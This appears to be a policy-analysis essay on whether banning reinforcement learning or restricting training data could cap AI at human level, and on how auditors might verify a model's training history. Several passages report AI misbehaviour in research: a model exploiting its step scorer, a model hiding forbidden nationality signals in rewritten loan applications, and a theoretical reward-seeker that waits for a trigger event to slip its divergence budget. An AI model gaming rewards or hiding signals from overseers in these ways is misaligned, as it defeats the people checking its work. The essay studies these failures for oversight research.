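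Whichever method is ahead, an imitation-only rule permits all of these student models if it doesn't specify which sources a model may imitate. Their developers trained them only to make recorded answers more likely, but those answers came from a model that had learned by trial and error and that anyone can download.

Distillation alone does more to spread an ability than to extend it. DeepSeek's best distilled model scored 72.6% on the AIME, below R1's 79.8%, and the company expects that surpassing human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. If every developer had obeyed a ban on reinforcement learning from the start, there would be no R1 to copy. A ban that began today, or that bound only some countries, would leave developers many models to copy. A student model could then improve on its teacher through rounds of filtered imitation.

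A rule could require training data to come from humans, but that would greatly change current practice. Recording experts at work is slow and expensive. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research assistants, describes two main ways to build fine-tuning data automatically: collecting correct solutions from a stronger model, and having the model learn repeatedly from its own output. Robot developers also use distillation to pass on skills that specialised models learned from rewards. Even pretraining data isn't purely human, because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text.

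### Scoring the steps instead of the result

Process-based feedback, in which a person scores each step, is a compromise between imitation and full reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried an automated version, in which a second model scored the steps, but abandoned it because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer.

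There is a less obvious problem with step scores. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that standard reinforcement learning adds up the scores over a whole task. An early step then gets credit for everything that follows, so the model learns steps that look good and also set up high scores later. These Google DeepMind researchers propose a stricter method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods choose a step to maximise different things:

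Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval

The approval is a forecast of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what the step led to. Under MONA, therefore, rewards from later steps can't flow back to earlier ones, and the approval can't depend on observed consequences.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe identical finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, then used the tone to decide. It scored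 higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. With MONA, it scored about as well as the permitted information allowed.

The researchers then had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the resulting score as the new approval for the first step. The hidden signals came back, even though the training still optimized only one step ahead.

Overseers can base their approval on outcomes to varying degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, from safest to least safe. In the safest, overseers ask whether a step would help them finish the task in their own way. Further down the list, they consult a prediction market or run the plan in a simulator. In the least safe, they carry out the whole plan in the real world and base their approval on what happened, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A rule that required only "human approval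 of each step" would allow all six. For example, the programmer who marks the shop model's steps could quietly run the tests first.

The definition of a step also matters. In *MONA*, a step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment. R1-Zero generated up to 65,536 tokens of reasoning and an answer before it received either, so each of its solutions was a single step by this definition. MONA allows a reward for the immediate result of a step, and one of the paper's experiments rewarded the model for code that passed tests. Read literally, a rule based on MONA would therefore have permitted R1-Zero's training. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps small enough to evaluate accurately, but a regulator would have to set a numerical limit.

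With short steps and honest forecasts, the method does limit what a model can learn, as a cap is meant to. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn such a move with MONA, because no overseer would have approved it in advance.

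However, MONA doesn't hold a model to human level. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for a step equals the expected result when an expert takes over after that step, the trained model does at least as well as the expert. It can do much better. Suppose a job has twenty steps, any mistake ruins it, and an expert gets each step right 95% of the time. The expert finishes about 36% of these jobs. If overseers can reliably recognise a correct step, a model trained on their approval could finish nearly all of them. People often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves, so a rule of this kind limits a model to what people can evaluate, which may be far beyond what they can do.

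### Staying close to an imitator

Another compromise allows rewards for outcomes but penalises the model for moving away from an imitator. The developer maximises

E[R(y)] − β D(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the imitator, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the same divergence that measures the gap between a model and human text, here taken between two models and with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the imitator as a starting belief and the reward as evidence, so that training produces an updated version of the imitator.

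A fixed limit on divergence from the imitator, rather than a penalty, looks like a promising way to define a cap. If the imitator succeeds with probability p, a model that always succeeds but otherwise behaves like the imitator has a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. Raising a 5% success rate to 100% takes 3 nats. Always doing something the imitator does once in 22,000 attempts takes 10 nats, and reliably guessing the 309-digit prime factor from the encryption example would take about 700. If the imitator behaved exactly as people do, a tight limit would keep the model from reliably doing anything that people almost never do.

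Real imitators only approximate people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al.) shows that a model can therefore stay close to its imitator while diverging greatly from people. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator wrongly gives it a probability of 1%, and the trained model matches the imitator by taking it 1% of the time. The model's divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from people is infinite. Good imitation training keeps D(people ‖ imitator) small and the penalty keeps D(model ‖ imitator) small, but neither limits D(model ‖ people).

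Their main theorem implies that more data doesn't solve this problem, at least for an ideal Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor gives some weight to every computable explanation of how people behave, and more to those that are short and fit the data. Any explanation that has worked so far can be extended with the clause "but after the first time event E happens, do whatever earns the most reward". If E has never happened, both versions fit the data equally well, so the longer one loses weight only for its extra length. If the clause takes 30 bits to write, the predictor gives the longer version at least 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the original. A reward-seeking model can then wait for E and switch to that behaviour permanently, for a total KL penalty of only about 21 nats.

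More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these events run out extremely slowly. They compare this to how self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A copy of it played a teacher in a conversation and earned rewards when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers gave it a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral, and this was better than risking a negative reply. The model used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the imitator also predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. Silent teachers were at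 least as common in longer conversations.

A language model isn't an ideal Bayesian predictor, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the whole failure. The experiment confirms that a model can stay within a small budget while behaving in ways people rarely would. But the model became a worse teacher, so the experiment doesn't show a model reaching superhuman ability the same way, and that part of the case is still theoretical.

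Cohen and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call a pessimistic imitator. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the plausible explanations assigns it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. With high probability, a model that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the people the imitator copies. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The stated aim is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", so its inventors don't regard it as a human-level cap either.

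When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it used a divergence penalty with a small coefficient of 0.001, but it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps, or about 26 times over 10,400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift but did not keep it close to the original base model, let alone to human behavior. A rule that relied on such a penalty would have to fix the reference model permanently and limit the total divergence from it.

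### What a definition would have to name

The formula can't distinguish the permitted methods from the forbidden ones, so a workable definition would have to specify where the copied behaviour comes from, what signal selects it, and how many rounds of training use the model's own new attempts.

| Training | Source of the behaviour | Signal that selects it | Rounds of the model's own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
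| Fine-tuning on programmers' repairs that pass tests | People | Test results | None |
| DeepSeek's distilled students | R1, which learned from outcomes | DeepSeek's curation | None |
| Corrêa and colleagues' planner | The model itself | A plan checker, then plan length | 5 |
| R1-Zero | The model itself | Correct answers in the right format | 650 |

(R1-Zero's count comes from its 10,400 training steps, since DeepSeek generated a fresh batch of answers for every 16.)

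The first row shows that the selection signal alone isn't enough to distinguish imitation from reinforcement learning. Test results select the repairs, just as they would in reinforcement learning, but a programmer wrote every repair. A rule could reasonably allow this. The resulting model might still beat the average programmer, or combine the skills of several, but it can't build on its own discoveries. The number of rounds isn't enough either, because the distilled students also have a zero in the last column, even though R1's hundreds of rounds of practice are part of what they learned. A rule therefore has to trace the source back through every earlier model.

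"Written by people" also needs a definition. A programmer who accepts a model's suggestion and tidies the variable names in one sense wrote the recorded repair, but the idea came from the model. If developers pay people for demonstrations without watching how they produce them, many of those people will presumably ask a chatbot.

Rounds can also be hard to count. CUA-Master starts each round of fine-tuning from the same base model, using a larger collection of successful attempts. Someone who compared only the first and last versions of the weights would find one ordinary fine-tuning run, because the earlier rounds appear only in the history of the data.

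Rounds of selection and training can happen without anyone planning them. Corrêa and colleagues note that people tend to publish a chatbot's answers when those answers work, and developers then train the next model on text from the web. Users have therefore selected some of the training data according to an implicit reward, and each new release adds a round. A developer could take part in this process for years without running a reinforcement-learning program. A rule that excluded it would have to govern what goes into the pretraining corpus as well as what happens after pretraining.

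## Does restricting the training data limit what a model can do?

A rule about the training corpus could aim to keep a model from learning one subject, such as virology, or to limit its general ability. Researchers have tested the first approach fairly well, and it works on the small models they have tried, although anyone who has the missing text can easily undo it. The evidence on limiting general ability is thinner and comes mostly from models trained on almost nothing written after some past date.

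### Withholding a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of some of them. The filtering had two stages. First, a word search looked for telltale terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 biology papers, and the researchers kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. A small classifier then scored the remaining documents, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold.

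*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, reports that the list had about 6,000 terms and the corpus had more than 400 million documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search flagged, about 8% of the pretraining corpus.

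The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on these questions by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not appear to decline.

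The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. That was more than ten times as long as models in which the researchers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. But 305 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the number used in the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing time for such a run costs about $50. Suitable text is harder to obtain, since the dataset and test used in these experiments cost more than $200,000 to make.

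An even easier way around the filter is to put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because they could still understand facts they hadn't learned in training.

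A filter can also miss much of what its designers want to remove. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach at Anthropic on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter lowered a model's score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its margin over chance, with no significant drop on other tests.

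In the same study, one classifier did best at sorting artificial examples of harmful and harmless documents. But when the researchers added it to the pipeline as a second check, the trained model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filter. An auditor who looked only at the classifiers' test results would have approved the wrong pipeline.

### Removing single words

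Removing a subject from training data is difficult partly because documents about other subjects can contain useful information about it. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In a news story about a refugee camp, their filter might hide the sentence about a skin disease and keep the rest.

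The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered model scored near chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, slightly worse than usual on biology, and about as well as usual on other subjects. When asked about bone cysts, a filtered model said they were a type of bacteria.

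Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, at least in this range. Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein models, which learn to fill in missing parts of a protein's sequence much as a language model fills in text. They withheld viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but improved just as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for $80 or less of chip time.

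This trend may not hold for the leading models, which are far larger. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through the filter, or from examples that a search tool gives it. They also found that small increases in labelling errors made the filter much less effective. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens.

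The reference labels are a separate problem, because the researchers got theirs with help from models much more capable than the ones they were training, and a developer at the frontier has no more capable model to use.

### Why this doesn't add up to a cap

The filtered models were as good as unfiltered ones at everything except the missing subject, and they could use that subject too once somebody supplied the text. Keeping general ability intact is good news for a developer who wants to keep weapons knowledge out of a public model, but it comes close to refuting the idea that restricting training data can cap a model at human level.

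If a rule withheld many subjects, its boundaries would be hard to draw because neighbouring fields overlap. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the strict filter for removing biology from a Wikipedia corpus also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. Dangerous biology is also easier to withhold than most subjects because good training text on it is scarce. Any library has books on ordinary medicine and computer programming, so a user could supply what was withheld by fine-tuning the model on such material or pasting a textbook into the prompt.

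For general abilities, there may be no particular text to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A fact about a virus appears in a small number of documents, but the ability to plan, follow a long argument or notice an error presumably comes from many kinds of text that no word list could identify. Rathi and Radford similarly note that their method removes tokens *about* medicine, which are not necessarily the tokens that make a model better at it.

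### Models that stop at a date

A cutoff date removes later text on every subject at once. Researchers have trained several "vintage" language models only on text from before some year, often to test forecasts without hindsight. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents, scientific journals and court decisions. Ranke-4B, built by a team of economic historians, is a family of models with 4 billion parameters each and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports 80 billion tokens of training data for a similar Polish project.

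In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens and compared it with other base models. Guessing would score about 25% on each of the three tests below.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters (billions) | Easier school science | Harder school science | Everyday common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
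| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

The vintage models look weak. On common sense, talkie only matches GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. What people didn't yet know in 1930 doesn't explain all of this weakness.

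Part of the gap between talkie and Qwen3-4B is due to writing style. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues had a language model rewrite many of the common-sense questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in nineteenth-century prose. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie's rose from 51.2% to 52.3%, which narrowed the gap from 15 points to less than two.

Another part comes from the many mistakes software makes when it turns scans of old pages into text. In one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City became "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

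They also trained a model on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computation as talkie. The modern model did better on average. Its lead roughly halved when questions that would make no sense in 1930 were left out, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. This is the best available evidence on how the age of a corpus affects general ability, and it suggests that most of the loss is in knowledge.

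The most interesting test is whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers can learn to program one. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few Python functions and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, a model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The vintage models did far worse than their modern twins but improved slowly and steadily with scale.

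This is a small version of Byrnes's proposed test, in which a model would have to learn linear algebra from textbooks in its prompt. The result so far supports Byrnes, since copying a function with one sign changed takes much less skill than programming. But the prompt contained only a few short functions, much less material than a textbook, and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on garbled scans is much weaker than what a leading developer could build from the same library. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

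### Could such a model rediscover later science?

Vintage models could in principle be used to test how far a model can get beyond its training data. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes the test as withholding the theory and giving the model only the earlier observations and some consistency requirements. It mentions one recent attempt, a project called Machina Mirabilis. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests on inventions from just after talkie's cutoff, such as Sikorsky's helicopter, Turing's theory of computation and photocopying.

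Disguising a problem is not enough to stop a modern model from recognizing it. In an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion parameters was asked which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. It chose correctly 87% of the time with the original names and 48% of the time, about chance, after the researchers replaced them. The exception was relativity, where it stayed at 100%. The researchers had renamed the variables in the formula, but any reader of physics would know its distinctive shape.

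If a 1911 model did produce general relativity, it would show that a model can go beyond what the writers of its corpus knew. That alone wouldn't put the model above human level, since Einstein produced the theory from much the same literature. The dates of later discoveries give a better measure of human level. If a pre-1931 model came up with the helicopter, the theory of computation and photocopying in its first week, it would have outdone any inventor of the time. That would be strong evidence that restricting the corpus doesn't cap a model at human level.

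Failure would be harder to interpret, because a model that answers barely a third of the harder school science questions correctly won't discover general relativity, whatever data it was trained on. The test will become informative only as vintage models get larger, and any limit seen today should loosen somewhat with size and better transcription.

### A library is not a person

A rule might instead restrict the corpus to human writing of any date. This might not keep a model at human level, because even talkie's corpus is far larger than what one person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for 60 years, would read about 2.6 billion words, or perhaps 3.5 billion tokens. The corpus is more than 70 times as long. It contains patents and physics papers up to 1930, including those of the best inventors and physicists, and a model trained on it can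 combine them in the ways that studies of chess imitators and simulated experts have measured.

Limiting a model's training text to one lifetime of reading wouldn't give it one person's ability. TypewriterLM was trained on about 15 lifetimes of reading, repeated more than twice, and scored barely above chance on harder school science. Current models need much more text than people do and still learn much less from it. A limit on the amount of text could therefore keep a model below human level, but nobody knows how much text would produce human-level ability, and that amount would fall every time somebody found a training method that let models learn more from each page.

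Much of what people publish also didn't originate with people. A journal article may include a table of star positions, a year of thermometer readings or the output of a simulation. Researchers also record and publish protein sequences, which a loose rule about human-produced data would allow even though no human composed them. Maiwald and colleagues' models learned from millions of these sequences and can estimate from the sequence alone how a mutation will affect a protein, which is hard to call imitation of a human skill. A strict rule could exclude tables of measurements, but measurements also appear in ordinary prose, as in the doctors' case notes.

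### What it would take to certify a clean corpus

AI systems have written a growing amount of the text on the web since 2023, so a model trained on recent web pages is partly imitating models trained by reinforcement learning.

Filtering out this text thoroughly would be difficult. Suppose a fifth of the pages in a new collection are machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly rejecting 2% of the human pages. These figures are invented, and the assumed accuracy is generous. About 1.3% of the remaining pages would be machine-written. In a filtered corpus of ten trillion tokens, that is about 126 billion tokens, nearly half the size of talkie's entire corpus. Fine-tuning on fewer than 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions was enough to improve a base model considerably, although the same solutions would have less effect if they were scattered through a huge corpus.

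The simplest remedy is to use only text from before 2023. Such a corpus would contain little AI writing, but the model's knowledge would become more outdated each year. Vintage models also show that a cutoff date is hard to enforce. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though its developers built a classifier to remove anachronisms.

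TypewriterLM picked up information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 from training data that was meant to predate 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced this to library catalogues, which often list a journal under the year it began, so a volume published decades later can be mistaken for pre-1913 text. Other leaks come from new introductions to old books and from footnotes.

Measured leakage is low. By the strictest standard, no vintage model in the comparison could correctly describe more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. But TypewriterLM could describe only 6.2% of the events *before* its cutoff, so the test would miss most of what had leaked. The result also depends on whether the model has been tuned to answer questions. As a base model, talkie recalled 2.9% of the events before its cutoff, but after tuning it recalled 34.5%, so an inspector who tested only the base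 model would have greatly underestimated what it had read.

Modern AI can also influence a model trained on an old corpus. Levine and colleagues found that newer, AI-based transcription systems tend to insert modern facts into old pages. They also used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers during training and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, their 7-billion-parameter version answered in bulleted lists. TypewriterLM's developers allowed only answers built from the words of an old source passage, plus a few common function words, but they had Claude write the questions for their first 1,000 examples.

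Certifying a corpus as human-written would therefore require recording who wrote each document, when that edition or volume appeared, and what software transcribed, translated or corrected it. The record would also have to cover fine-tuning examples and any AI system that selected or scored them. An author's signature would prove little for anything written since 2023, because the author may have used a chatbot.

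An inspector could check such records by sampling. If none of 3,000 randomly drawn documents is machine-written, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the corpus is. In a corpus the size of the one behind *Deep Ignorance*, 0.1% is still more than 400,000 documents. The check also works only if the inspector can recognise machine-written text and the developer trained the model only on this corpus.

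## Can an outsider tell how a finished model was trained?

Suppose an inspector arrives after training and has no reason to trust the developer's records. With the least access, the inspector can only ask the model questions and read its answers. A more cooperative developer might also reveal the probability the model assigns to each token, or hand over the weights. Many tests also require an earlier version of the model, such as its base model, which an outsider often can't get.

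A regulator that wants to punish a developer has to prove that the developer used a forbidden training method. Being confident that a ban is holding requires checking every large model and establishing that its developer used no such method, which is much harder, even for a single model, than proving a violation.

### One set of weights, several possible histories

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same weights. They were studying cases where a person asks a company to remove their data from a model and the company has to show that it did. They compare the model to a castle built from Lego bricks lent by friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick is in it. Even a record of every intermediate version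 of the model doesn't formally prove that a particular piece of data played no part. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) had already noted that models trained on different data can have the same parameters.

The same problem applies to training methods. Reinforcement learning on the shop's repairs can have the same effect on the weights as imitating the successful ones. Imitation also works the same way whether the model or a programmer wrote the repairs, so the weights don't show who wrote them, even though a rule might treat the two cases very differently.

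Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim an auditor could check is that the developer followed a particular procedure designed for outside scrutiny. Their result is about proof, but a model's weights and answers can still be strong evidence for one training history over another, and researchers have tried to measure how strong.

### Was this text in the training data?

A membership test is meant to determine whether a model's training data included a particular text. The simplest test checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well, but a model also predicts an easy text well without having seen it.

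Some early tests of whether a text was in a model's training data looked good because researchers compared documents from before the model's cutoff date with documents from after it. The two groups differ in topics and vocabulary, so simple classifiers could separate them without using the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that the reported success came largely from how researchers built the two sets. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Large models are trained on an enormous number of texts, each used only a few times, and many texts outside the training data closely resemble texts inside it.

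The tests might have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, therefore tried one of the strongest known tests, which compares the suspect model with many others trained with and without a given text. They trained more than 4,000 models to do this. They measured how often the test ranked a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. Under realistic conditions the score stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model, with about a billion parameters, it was 0.553.

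Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, from the same starting point and with the same data in the same order. The only planned difference was that they replaced some of the data with added documents. To select these, they matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then used a coin flip to choose one from each pair. The published model, trained without the added documents, served as the control.

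When the model was trained once on a document it had never seen before, that document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs. But when the test was set to wrongly flag 1% of the documents outside the training data, it caught only 3.8% of those inside it. If one document in 500 came from the training data, more than 99% of the flags would be wrong.

Whole collections are easier to detect. An inspector could detect training on a collection about 80% of the time using 13 pairs of documents, each matching a document from the collection with a similar one known to be outside the training data. If the inspector had only the published checkpoint from before that stage of training, it took 87 pairs. The method works only with such comparison documents. Training once on an arXiv paper raised its log-probability by 0.023 nats per token relative to its partner, but papers the model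 had never been trained on gained 0.042, apparently because it had been trained on similar papers. An inspector without good comparison documents could easily accuse a developer of using a forbidden collection when it had used a permitted one on the same subject.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary membership tests cannot prove that a model was trained on a particular text. To measure how often a test wrongly indicates that it was, one would need to know how the same model would have behaved without the text. Nobody outside a company has a version of its commercial model trained without that text.

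Watermarks, long passages that the model reproduces word for word, and random strings planted in advance can also be evidence that a model was trained on a particular text. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and a model later assigns that number a higher probability than every other nine-digit number. If the model wasn't trained on the article, the chance of this result is at most one in a billion. The result is therefore very strong evidence that the model was trained on the article, and the test requires no base model. But a model that fails the test may have been trained on the article without memorising the number.

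Tests can do better on fine-tuning data if the inspector has the model from before fine-tuning. In one experiment with GPT-2, the test in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) caught 66.3% of the fine-tuning texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. According to *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), many existing tests don't work on reinforcement learning, because it raises the model's reward without directly raising the probability of any recorded answer. Membership tests are therefore least useful for reinforcement learning, which is the kind of training a ban would most often target.

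### Clearing a model of one dataset

*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for showing that a model was not trained on a particular dataset. The test uses a reference model known not to have trained on the dataset, for example because its training ended before the data was published. It ranks the documents by how difficult they are for each model, then compares the two rankings. Models that haven't trained on the documents tend to produce similar rankings, but training on them changes a model's ranking. For a set of arXiv papers, the correlation between one small model's ranking and a reference model's fell from 0.82 to 0.45 after the small model was trained on the papers.

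To decide how much agreement is enough, the researchers train a copy of the reference model on the dataset while also making it imitate the suspect. The copy roughly shows how the suspect would behave if it had seen the data. They clear the suspect if its ranking is significantly closer to the original reference model's than to the copy's.

On all eight datasets, the test correctly found that four models had not been trained on the data, and it never made that finding for the model that had. But when Shetty and colleagues used smaller reference models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, the test wrongly found that the trained model had not used the data on three of four datasets at each size. The largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, and the method assumes that the developer used either the whole dataset or none of it.

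A successful test would also show only that the developer didn't use one named dataset. A ban on training with machine-written text, or with a model's own attempts, covers data that the inspector has never seen and can't name. *Training Witnesses* (2026) notes more generally that such statistical tests can usually show only that a developer used some data.

### Traces in the weights

Reinforcement learning often leaves most of a model's weights apparently unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models from before and after each stage of training, and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

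| Training stage | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, range across published models | 68.5–96.0% |
| Reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 6–15% |
| Imitation of the model's own selected answers | 91.2% |
| The same, over repeated rounds | 69.4% |
| Training on preferences between unfamiliar answers | about 7% |

The first three rows seem to offer a good way to detect how a model was trained. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a more careful measure of change and still found a clear gap. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights, whichever algorithm the developer uses.

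The last three rows show that the trace isn't specific to reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues think it appears mainly when a model trains on text close to what it would have written itself. Training a model to imitate its own selected answers leaves the trace. Preference training, which they count as reinforcement learning, doesn't leave it if the answers are unfamiliar to the model.

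Part of the explanation is rounding. Developers commonly run models in a 16-bit number format in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight can disappear. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, but one step at a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003, so it would need about 26 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, 2026) found that about 99% of weights look the same from one step to the next, even though training pushes nearly all of them slightly. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the apparent sparsity largely vanished.

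The trace appears after both reinforcement learning and repeated imitation of a model's own successes, so it is more useful than it first seems for a rule that treats such imitation as reinforcement learning. It doesn't reveal distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Zhu and colleagues found only 2.8% of weights unchanged in one of DeepSeek's distilled students, which is what ordinary fine-tuning on human examples would produce.

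The test also requires a copy of the model from immediately before the training stage in question. DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning when it made R1, so an inspector who had only the base model and the finished one would see the combined effect of every stage. Finding few changed weights is therefore moderate evidence that a model learned from its own outputs, while finding many is almost no evidence that it didn't.

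There may be better traces of the training method. Zhu and colleagues found that, for a given model, reinforcement learning tends to change the same regions even with different data and algorithms, and that it disturbs the dominant patterns in the weights less than fine-tuning does. They studied models with known histories, and a regulator would still need to know how often a detector based on these findings makes mistakes.

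### Traces in the answers

An inspector who sees only a model's answers might look for a lack of variety. Reinforcement learning largely redistributes probability among answers the model could already give, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also describes, so lower-scoring answers can become rare. If asked for a hundred repairs, the shop's base model might write thirty different ones and the trained model only five.

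Without the base model, though, the inspector wouldn't know whether five is unusually few. Imitation can also make a model repetitive. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that distilled models choose many tokens with near certainty when they answer questions from their training data. Low variety is weak evidence for reinforcement learning, and high variety doesn't rule it out, since a developer can make a model's answers more varied by raising the temperature.

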